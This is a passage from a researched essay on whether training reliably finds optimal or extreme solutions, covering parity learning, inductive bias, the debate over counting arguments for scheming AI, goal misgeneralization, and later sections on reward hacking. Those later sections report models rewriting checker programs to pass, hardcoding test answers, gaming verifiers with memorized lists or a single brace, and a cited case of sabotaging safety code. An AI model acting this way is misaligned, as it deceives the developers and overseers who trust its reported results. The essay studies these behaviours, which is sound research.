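Because the bound is an average over rules, one particular rule might still be easy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) closes part of this gap. It covers ordinary networks with one hidden layer, trained from a standard random start with a little random noise in every step. For any fixed rule with enough chosen positions, these networks need exponentially many steps to do noticeably better than guessing. With 10,000 training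 steps, the guarantee requires more than about 165 chosen positions, so it does not apply to the 30-bit experiment.

Training can also fail without getting trapped in a bad valley. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, simplified relatives of neural networks that combine intermediate results along the branches of a tree. These models can represent parity rules, and the same kind of argument shows that gradient descent can't learn them quickly. Yet from every point short of the optimum, some path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill. Furman and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from saddle points, where the surface is level without being a minimum. Near the one they analyzed for the parity of n bits, moving the parameters a small distance r lowers the loss by at most

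C r^(n/2 + 1),

where C is a constant. For 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is C × 10⁻¹⁷. A way down exists, but the ground is so flat that gradient descent could take an extremely long time to follow it.

### Memorizing parity labels and learning the rule

A network can fit a list of parity labels without being able to learn the parity rule. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) generated images of 13-by-13 grids, with each square black with probability 1/2, and labeled each image by whether its number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on 1,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others. It learned the training labels but did no better than guessing on the test images.

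On this evidence, the network treated the labels much as it would have treated random ones. The kernel K from the theory of random labels helps explain why the first task was feasible and the second was not. With n training examples there are n independent patterns of error, and for an average pattern the loss starts to fall at a rate of about G²/n. For 1,000 pictures the rate is G²/1,000, which is fast enough for ordinary training. If the loss covers all possible pictures, n is 2¹⁶⁹, or about 7 × 10⁵⁰, and the rate is practically zero. In that case the patterns of error are the parity rules, so this is the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues in another form.

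When the strings are short, memorizing all their labels is practically the same as finding the rule. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits. A full table of 30-bit strings and their labels has over a billion rows. Someone with enough memory and computing time could still train a huge network on that table, but this would replace the search for the rule with a list of every label it produces.

### Special starting points and worked steps

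Parity is an easy problem for a different method. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i is among the chosen ones and 0 otherwise, and count in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each labeled string is then an equation. If 110 is odd, 011 is odd and 111 is even, the equations are

v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

The first and third give v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, typically finds a 30-bit rule from a few more than 30 examples in a fraction of a second. Gradient descent on the average loss fails even with billions of examples. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the difference to averaging, which can lose constraints that each example contains.

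With a batch size of 1, each update in stochastic gradient descent depends on a single example rather than an average over many. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) uses this to design a network whose starting parameters make it imitate another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, while stochastic gradient descent trains it. The design works for any problem that some fast algorithm can learn from examples, and the builder doesn't need to know which rule is the target. So gradient-based training can sometimes learn parities.

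The result depends on small batches. For training with batches of m examples and random noise of size σ in each step, Abbe and Sandon proved that

error rate ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + c)^(1/4).

Here c is the average squared correlation between two random rules, which is 2⁻ᵈ for parities. J is the sum of the lengths of the steps that the same training would take on randomly labeled data. If the batches are large enough, the second term is almost zero and the network does little better than chance. For a batch of one, the bound generally doesn't rule anything out.

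This qualification matters for the theory, but it barely supports the claim that training optimizes arbitrary objectives. Shoshani and Shamir call the required architecture and initialization contrived, and nobody trains practical networks that way. The search for the rule succeeds because Abbe and Sandon built a search method into the initial parameters.

A more practical remedy is to supervise intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with examples made of k pictures, each showing a single line. The label was whether an odd or even number of the lines sloped a given way. A network trained only on this label made slower progress as k grew, and eventually none, even with 20,000 training steps. When the researchers also supplied the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough for a clear advantage.

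Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyzed the same remedy for a simplified one-layer transformer. They split the parity of eight chosen bits into seven two-bit parities: four on pairs of the chosen bits, two on pairs of those results, and one on the last pair. With 16 positions there are 12,870 possible sets of eight, but only 120 possible pairs for each of the first four parities. They proved that training with slightly inaccurate gradients fails without supervision of these steps, even on a finite set of examples, but that a single gradient update is enough with it. However, a teacher has to know the chosen positions to write out the steps, so the teacher must have already solved the problem.

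In some cases, including some worked examples in the training data is enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of all 50 bits in a string. A quarter of the training examples worked through the string bit by bit, while the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the model's most likely response was still a short guess. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%.

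At that stage the model wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and was right when it did, whereas its short answers were right only half the time. If training keeps only the correct responses, the odds of a long response double with each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then 4:3. Tsilivis and colleagues proved for a simplified model that this works as long as the share of worked examples is not exponentially small in the number of bits. Here, reinforcement learning selected a method that the training text already contained rather than discovering a new one.

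Other recent theory also ties success to intermediate steps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) shows that a reward for each step lets a simplified transformer learn all the steps of a parity in one update. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning parity when the steps are written out than when they aren't. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn to follow links through a graph from a reward for the final answer alone if easy examples are common, and that learning becomes infeasible as they disappear.

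### Certificates of optimality

A perfect solution can be recognized for parities and one-way functions, and also for random labels, where the lowest possible loss is known to be zero. In general, though, a score shows only that the best possible score is at least that high. Showing that a solution is optimal also requires a separate argument for an upper limit on the score, and the solution must reach that limit.

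For open-ended objectives, the best possible value is usually unknown. This is true even for the basic training of language models, which lowers the cross-entropy of the next token. The loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows exactly how unpredictable. A developer can see that the loss has stopped falling, but not how far it is from the lowest possible value.

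Mathematics has good examples of scores that looked unbeatable but weren't. One old problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a family of better arrangements. Before then, a training run that matched the grid's score would have seemed to reach the optimum.

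In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports a similar surprise about the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. The standard fast method takes time proportional to n log n, and nobody had improved on this since the 1960s. An AI-written paper from October 2026 lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999. This has no practical benefit, but it shows that the standard method was not optimal, despite sixty years without improvement. Another paper in the same release multiplies two n-by-n matrices in time proportional to n^(9/4), where the earlier record exponent was about 2.37. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, but the new result alone doesn't show whether it can be lower than 2.25.

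Sometimes a partial certificate is available. The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard technique, semidefinite programming, quickly computes an upper limit on the best score and a division that achieves at least about 87.8% of that limit. Anyone can then check how close a particular solution is to the limit without knowing the optimum.

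The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed and which has since been proved, concerns how much further a fast method could go. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes it roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. Aaronson explains that it implies that doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is NP-hard for a whole range of problems. For Max Cut, a fast method that always beat 87.8% would therefore yield fast methods for every problem in the class NP.

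Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that finding the exact optimum of Max Cut is NP-hard. This result applies to training because a training run is an algorithm. Unless all NP problems have fast solutions, no training method can quickly reach the optimum of every objective, or in many cases even get close. These are worst-case results, however, and the problems people care about may be much easier.

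### Proofs from trained models

The best reply for defenders of the original argument is an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Even if gradient descent fails on a 30-bit parity, trained models now solve problems that specialists couldn't solve for decades. The proof was among 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal frontier model produced the manuscripts, and the company also published versions of proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The Unique Games proof has a Lean version.

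The proof is also strange, because the trained system went far outside the methods that experts expected to work. Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" through a recursive construction, and that the paper was nearly unreadable without help from AI.

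Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. The Unique Games proof is not among the exceptions the article names. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His doubt is about how the results were produced, which does not affect the Lean check of the Unique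 Games proof.

Another result that year involved far more search. Quanta Magazine reports that in September, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and that Lean confirmed the proof. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

Gradient descent's share in these achievements is hard to isolate, but it clearly does not account for all of them. It shaped the models' parameters, presumably by training them to predict text and then reinforcing successful reasoning. The models then reasoned for hours about the particular problem. If the parameters stayed fixed during that time, as they do in ordinary use of a language model, gradient descent played no part in that stage. Members of an OpenAI team that worked on olympiad mathematics told Scientific American that they had used reinforcement learning,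 but that toward the end they also let the model think for hours before answering, which brought "surprising gains".

Some announcements leave this division unclear. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the model had solved over 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". That could mean that the model had been trained for less than a month when it solved them, or that it solved some of them during training. In the second case, what it learned from one problem might have helped it solve the next.

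The trained model still contributed much to the result. OpenAI says that its unit-distance result came from a general-purpose reasoning model rather than a system that other software guided through proof strategies. Much of the search apparently took place in the model's own reasoning, and training had improved that reasoning enough for the search to succeed in hours.

Even so, the proofs do not show that training reached the optimum of its objective. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that it trained a network on a reward for proving the Unique Games Conjecture until a proof appeared. The model became good at reasoning in general, and someone then gave it this problem. The model also failed often. Even if each of the 722 manuscripts settled a different problem, they would cover only 18% of the 4,000 problems OpenAI posed.

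The successes also involve objectives that are well suited to search. A program can check a formal proof completely, so one success among many failures is enough. No comparable check exists for the best business strategy or the most persuasive speech. A perfect check is not sufficient either, since a proposed input to a one-way function is easy to check but the right input is infeasible to find. Mathematics seems to differ because experience with other proofs helps with a new one, whereas inverting a one-way function once does not help with the next case.

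The reply therefore works against a narrow reading of the evidence on parities. An assessment of what AI systems can achieve should count training, search and checking together, and the combination reaches solutions that gradient descent would probably never find by following the slope of a right-or-wrong score. But these systems succeed because of what their models have learned and how they search, and the random-label experiment provides no evidence about either.

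### Random changes around pretrained models

An experiment from March 2026 suggests that even the last stage of training depends less on the optimizer than one might think. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, started from language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. They added small random numbers to all the parameters and tested the altered models on mathematics, programming and other tasks. If θ stands for the original parameters and s for the score on a task, they measured the probability that a random change ε improves the score by at least m:

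δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

The share of random parameter changes that improved performance on a task was negligible for small models, but it rose steadily with size across models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, most random changes helped, although one would expect very few to help in a space with billions of dimensions. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others.

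Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that uses no gradients. They generate up to 5,000 random variants of a model, keep the 50 that score best on some training problems, and answer each new problem by a vote among those 50. With the same training compute, the method mostly matched or beat standard ones, including GRPO.

Part of that success comes from the voting. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, one run with 2,000 variants reached 70% accuracy, while GRPO and two other standard methods reached about 79% when they also used a vote over 50 answers. The single best variant did substantially worse than the group of 50. Many of the gains were also superficial. On a set of grade-school problems, 19.0 percentage points came from correcting the format of answers and 12.3 from correcting answers that the original model had gotten wrong.

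The 12.3 points are still an improvement in mathematics, and it was made without gradients. When good solutions are this common near the starting point, the success of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the optimizer is powerful. Gan and Isola suggest that this abundance may also partly explain why random rewards sometimes improve a model, since an update in an arbitrary direction has a fair chance of helping.

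However, gradient descent created the starting point. When Gan and Isola applied their method to untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. They reproduced the contrast with a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without earlier training, random changes had almost no effect on its predictions. After training on many kinds of curves, some random changes made it continue a straight line well. Pretraining is also the kind of task gradient descent handles best, because the text supplies the right next token at every position.

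The benefits of random changes leveled off for the largest models and the largest numbers of variants. Gan and Isola think further progress on these tasks may require looking farther from the pretrained parameters, where good solutions could again be too rare to find without a more structured search.

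## Behavior on inputs outside the training data

Success in the random-label experiment depended only on the outputs for the training pictures. But most people who use a trained system give it new inputs. A policy with a perfect training score might behave sensibly on them, or it might do something extreme that never came up in training and so was never penalized.

### Three points and many curves

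Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the target for each is the number itself. The straight line f(x) = x fits all three examples perfectly, and so does

f(x) = x + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number k, because the second term is zero at every training input. At x = 10 the output is 10 + 720k, which can be any number at all, depending on k. The curves that minimize the loss therefore include both ordinary and wildly extreme ones, and the loss is zero for all of them.

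The curve that gradient descent finds depends on how the model is parameterized. Suppose the model is a + bx + cx² + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2), with parameters a, b, c and k. The last term is zero at every training input, so training never changes k. If all four parameters start at zero, training ends at the straight line.

Now write the same family of curves as a + bx + cx² + dx³ and start again from zero. For models like this, which are weighted sums of fixed features, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters. (Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues had already shown this in the random-label paper.) The perfect fits have a = 0, b = 1 + 2k, c = −3k and d = k, so the sum is

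(1 + 2k)² + 9k² + k² = 1 + 4k + 14k²,

which is smallest at k = −1/7.

| Model and starting point | Output at 1.5 | Output at 3 | Output at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, all parameters start at 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Second model, all parameters start at 0 | 1.55 | 2.14 | −93 |
| First model, k starts at 1 and the rest at 0 | 1.13 | 9 | 730 |

The two models can express the same curves, and all three runs reach zero loss. The fitted curves are nearly the same between the training points, but far from those points they differ enormously.

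Random-label fitting measures how well training controls a model's outputs on the training inputs. The model's behavior on other inputs depends on the training method's inductive bias, meaning which of the equally good fits it tends to reach. The fourth step of the argument, from extreme optima to extreme policies, therefore needs a premise about inductive bias as well as one about optimization.

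### Good and bad fits in real networks

Large networks also have perfect fits that behave very differently on new inputs. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched for bad ones by adding a term to the loss:

L(θ) = (1 − β) × average of −log p(x, y) over the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p(x, y)) over a "poison" set.

Here p(x, y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y for input x, and β sets the weight of the second term, which is small when the network gets the poison examples wrong. These examples come from the same source as the training data, so a network that learns to fail on them usually fails on other new examples too.

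Huang and colleagues first trained networks to separate two classes of points that wind around each other in a spiral. Ordinary training reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. They also started poisoned training from the parameters at every tenth epoch of the ordinary run. Each time, they found a nearby solution with almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary and a poisoned network both classified every training picture correctly, but the ordinary network scored 97.1% on the test set and the poisoned one scored 28.2%.

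The bad solutions fit the original training data, but the researchers needed a different objective to find them. The experiment therefore shows that such solutions exist close to the path of ordinary training, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever end at one.

*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* shows that training can reach a solution that fits the training data but does poorly on test data, given a bad enough starting point. The researchers first trained networks on randomly labeled, slightly damaged copies of the training pictures, then switched to the true labels and trained as usual. The table gives test accuracy for one network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

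| Training on the true labels | From a random start | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With altered copies of the pictures | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With altered copies and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

After the network had fit the random labels, plain training changed its parameters only slightly, just enough to correct its answers on the training pictures. Adding momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones, was enough to remove nearly all of the damage from the random labels. Combining altered copies of the pictures with weight decay was also enough. These methods barely changed the training score but greatly changed behavior on new pictures.

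Huang and colleagues attribute the usual success of training mostly to the shape of the loss surface. They trained one image network with 13 different methods, two of which did not use gradients, and it generalized well every time. They propose that fits that generalize well lie in wide basins of low loss, while fits that generalize badly lie in narrow ones. In high dimensions, a small difference in width makes a huge difference in volume. For a network with 269,722 parameters, the size of one they trained, a basin 1% wider in every direction has more than 10^1,165 times the volume. If a training method's chance of ending in a basin were roughly proportional to the basin's volume, it would almost never end in a narrow one.

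Later measurements support part of this. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed a better way to estimate the share of parameter space that behaves like a given network. For a small language model, the share was about one in 10^360,000,000. A poisoned image network occupied less space than an ordinary one by the end of training, although it had occupied more for much of the run. They think the strongest form of the hypothesis, that training finds each fit with probability exactly proportional to its volume, is likely false for real networks, and they favor weaker versions. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) offers theoretical support. If one draws weights at random and keeps only the networks that fit the data, a typical one generalizes, provided that a narrow network could have produced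 the labels.

However, a large volume does not guarantee good behavior. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of standard image datasets. A network trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST also fits any 600 of them, so training on those 600 could in principle reach the same solution. That solution is far better than the ones training on the 600 does reach, but its basin is much smaller when measured on the small dataset, and training on the 600 never finds it. More data shrinks the basins of poor solutions faster than those of good ones. The bias toward large basins therefore favors good behavior only when there are enough examples to rule out the large basins of poor solutions.

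### The dispute over counting arguments

Some arguments about hidden goals also begin with the number of possible fits. *Scheming AIs*, a report by Joe Carlsmith, discusses the possibility of a "schemer", a model that pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later. According to one argument in the report, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any goal, since behaving well during training would help it pursue that goal afterward. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn a high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

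Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. Consider a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

A function picked uniformly at random from this set would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. If counting functions were a good way to predict the result of training, almost every trained network would fail on new problems, yet real networks learn to add. Belrose and Pope cite the spiral experiment as evidence that networks can represent the functions that fail, so an inability to represent them would not explain this success.

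They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give each possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favor any. Under this rule, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum post that continues the dispute, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the center, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint from the whole disk. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is generated.

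In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objects that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or parameter settings that produce them, because training searches over those. He gives the example of points that lie on a line. Countless functions pass through the points, and only one of them is the line. But a great many programs compute the line, because a short program can do so and the remaining space can be filled with comments.

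Suppose every program is 10,000 bits long, a program for the line needs 100 of those bits, and a table of the memorized points needs 1,000. The line then leaves 9,900 bits free and the table leaves 9,000, so there are 2^9,900 programs for the line and at most 2^9,000 that use the table. Programs for the line outnumber those that use the table by a factor of at least 2^900. This count predicts generalization, much as the volume hypothesis does for networks.

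Hubinger's correction defends the counting argument against the parody, but it also changes the original argument. The number of possible goals now matters much less than how much of a program or network each goal takes up, which nobody in the exchange can calculate for a real model. One later commenter on the essay argues that the result still favors schemers, because a program that leaves the goal blank, to be filled with whatever happens to be in memory, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Another asks what counting adds once simplicity sets the weights. Hubinger grants that he has no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks.

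Other critics argue that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The experiments partly support this. Plain training from a random start generalizes reasonably well without special techniques, so not everything depends on later fixes. But Huang and colleagues also trained a linear model on CIFAR-10 with about as many parameters as their network. Both fitted the training data perfectly, yet the linear model classified 49% of the test pictures correctly and the network 92%. So not every large model generalizes well by default, and people chose the designs that do. One commenter on the essay argues that when a model generalizes badly, developers notice, collect more varied data and try again, which makes inductive bias look more favorable to human wishes than it is.

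The most serious weakness in the parody is that a test set reveals overfitting but might not reveal scheming. A schemer would answer new examples from the same source correctly because doing so serves its purpose. Good test scores therefore refute the prediction of overfitting but are compatible with either kind of goal. Belrose and Pope cite research in which performance carried over to test data that looked fairly different, but that data still consists of ordinary tasks, which a schemer would have the same reason to do well on.

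So they are right that a bare count of functions or goals is weak evidence of what training produces. But their conclusion that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less needs evidence about inductive bias, and they offer only brief arguments of that kind. For example, they note that networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to switch its behavior on a subtle cue. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a middle position that seems about right: counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train these systems.

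### Appeals to simplicity

Both sides of this dispute rely on the idea that training favors simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues find a gap in the use of this idea to explain why networks generalize. Researchers who give this explanation first identify a bias toward certain perfect fits, such as those with small parameters or smooth outputs. They then call this bias a preference for simplicity and assume that simpler fits predict better.

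The guarantee from classical learning theory applies to whole classes of models, and it holds even if every model in a simple class is complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about individual models. Some bounds do apply to single networks, but they give a strong guarantee only if the networks that fit the data are ones the theorist rated as likely beforehand.

The simplicity of a single model also depends on the language used to describe it. For example, small parameters gave a straight line in one description of the cubic curves and an output of −93 in the other. Counting parameters is no more reliable. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, yet choosing α appropriately can label arbitrarily many suitably placed points in any way.

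Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to close the gap. The world might be simple, people might collect and organize data in ways that build simple patterns into it, or a particular bias might suit a particular field. The last has the most concrete support, since photographs have statistical regularities that image networks seem well suited to exploit. But a bias that works for photographs may not work for goals. Anyone who claims that an honest goal is simpler than a deceptive one, or the reverse, has to specify how the goals are described and show that training favors goals that are simple under that description.

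### A coin that moved

A reinforcement learning agent can do well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal on new inputs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

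Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so further optimization on those levels could not have distinguished the two goals. Running past a coin scores badly by the intended objective, so it is not an extreme form of coin collecting, and knowing the optimum of that objective would not have helped anyone predict it.

Some of the agent's apparent successes were accidents. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, and the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

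When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay sees this as evidence against pessimistic counting, since countless strange policies would also fit the varied levels, but training found the intended one. That is a fair point about this game, but the designers knew which two features they had to separate, and varying the levels helped less elsewhere. In a maze where the cheese was always in an area near the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large.

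The same commenter notes that language models can follow instructions in other languages after instruction training in English, although nothing in the English examples requires this. But the model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained partly on two-branch search problems still checked only two branches when there were ten.

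## Unintended and extreme behavior that training has produced

Researchers have watched training produce unwanted high-scoring policies, so the worry about them need not rest on experiments with random labels. This behavior is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Cases differ in how much they support the argument about extreme optima, and three grades help to sort them. A behavior is unintended if it earns its reward by a shortcut the designers would reject. It is unusual if the starting model almost never did it. It is extreme if it earns close to the highest reward any policy could earn.

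"Extreme" here refers to how high a behavior scores, not how strange it looks. A dull one-line trick may get the maximum score and so be more extreme than a bizarre answer.

How training found the behavior also matters. The starting model may already have done it occasionally, the training material may have contained hints of it, or training may have rewarded steps toward it. A complicated exploit found without any such help would be strong evidence that training can search.

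### A boat that circled for points

The best-known case dates from 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by trial and error. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

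The behavior was unintended, and surely unusual for a boat that starts out steering more or less at random. Circling takes a long series of well-timed turns, but it doesn't show that training can find complicated exploits unaided, because the reward was dense. Every target earned points, so a boat that had made only half a circle already scored more than one that had missed the lagoon. Whether the behavior was extreme is unknown, because nobody worked out the highest possible score.

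### Changing the test instead of solving the problem

Language models offer cleaner experiments. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave models an arithmetic game in which they had to combine a few numbers to reach a target. Each model received two files. One held the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other held a program to check the answer. The model could rewrite both files, so it could pass the check without solving the problem. Training rewarded only passing the check, apart from a basic reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately recorded whether the arithmetic was right and counted a pass with wrong arithmetic as cheating.

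The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to eight models directly. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at arithmetic. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, which is common practice. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a problem, so about 1.2% of the solutions, fewer than 200, contained cheating.

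After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began cheating, and in the final evaluation they cheated more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating examples, of which there were fewer than 200, and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The cheating examples had therefore supplied the coverage that reinforcement learning needed.

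The examples also influenced which trick the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by making the checking program pass everything, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated about 60% of the time, by changing the target to a number it could reach. This case is more interesting because the model had seen no examples. Still, it could edit both files, and the trick requires changing only one number. A model could do that by accident, for instance by miscopying the target, and training would reward the mistake.

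Gupta and Joshi, in their review of faulty rewards, cite this experiment as evidence that model families differ, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the same solutions. But the original study also found that the resistance of at least one Llama model depended on how much cheating it had seen. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, raising the share that cheated to 5%, 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B, which had cheated less than 20% of the time after the first round of fine-tuning, now cheated about 80% of the time at all three levels.

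The cheating spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, a monitoring model classified 4% of the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions as cheating, compared with 41% after both stages of training. The cheating solutions had the answers to the visible tests written directly into the program. Khalifa and colleagues also describe a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks later sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Such behavior is an unwanted side effect of training, not a high-scoring solution to the original task.

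### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program checks the answer by applying it to the same trains, so an answer that simply names each eastbound train also passes, even though it can't classify any other train. This is much like fitting random labels, except that the memorized labels are in the answer and not in the network's parameters.

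To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and tested the same answer again, which breaks a list of old names but not a real rule. Some answers from GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models failed this test, but none from the GPT-4 models or Ministral did. Of the 498 shortcuts found, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Its parameters were presumably the same each time, but more reasoning gave it more opportunity to find the shortcut.

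Released models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one base model with the same procedure, changing only the checker. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed trains opened partway through training and kept growing. When the checker renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. Gupta and Joshi say the gap started at about step 250 and was 3.5 points out of 10 at step 500.

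This is the clearest evidence here that a faulty reward can cause a shortcut. The published description mentions no hint or demonstration, and the shortcut's late start suggests that the base model rarely gave such lists. But listing names is easy for any language model, and the 3.5-point gap means that the shortcut accounted for only about a third of the available reward.

### Faulty checkers

Correct mathematical answers can take many forms, so some developers use a language model as a second checker. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a program that compared answers and a small language model that rechecked every answer the program rejected. They had fine-tuned the small model to judge answers better, and its judgments did improve on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training steps, however, the reward rose sharply without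 a matching improvement in the scores from an independent grader, GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B's actual performance eventually collapsed, because it had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the small model often accepted.

Nobody had hinted at the exploit of answering with a single brace, and the reward gave no credit for coming close to it. A brace is an unusual answer to a mathematics problem, but it is only one character long, so a model might well produce it at some point over thousands of attempts. On a problem the model can't solve, an answer that the checker wrongly accepts even 30% of the time may be its only source of reward.

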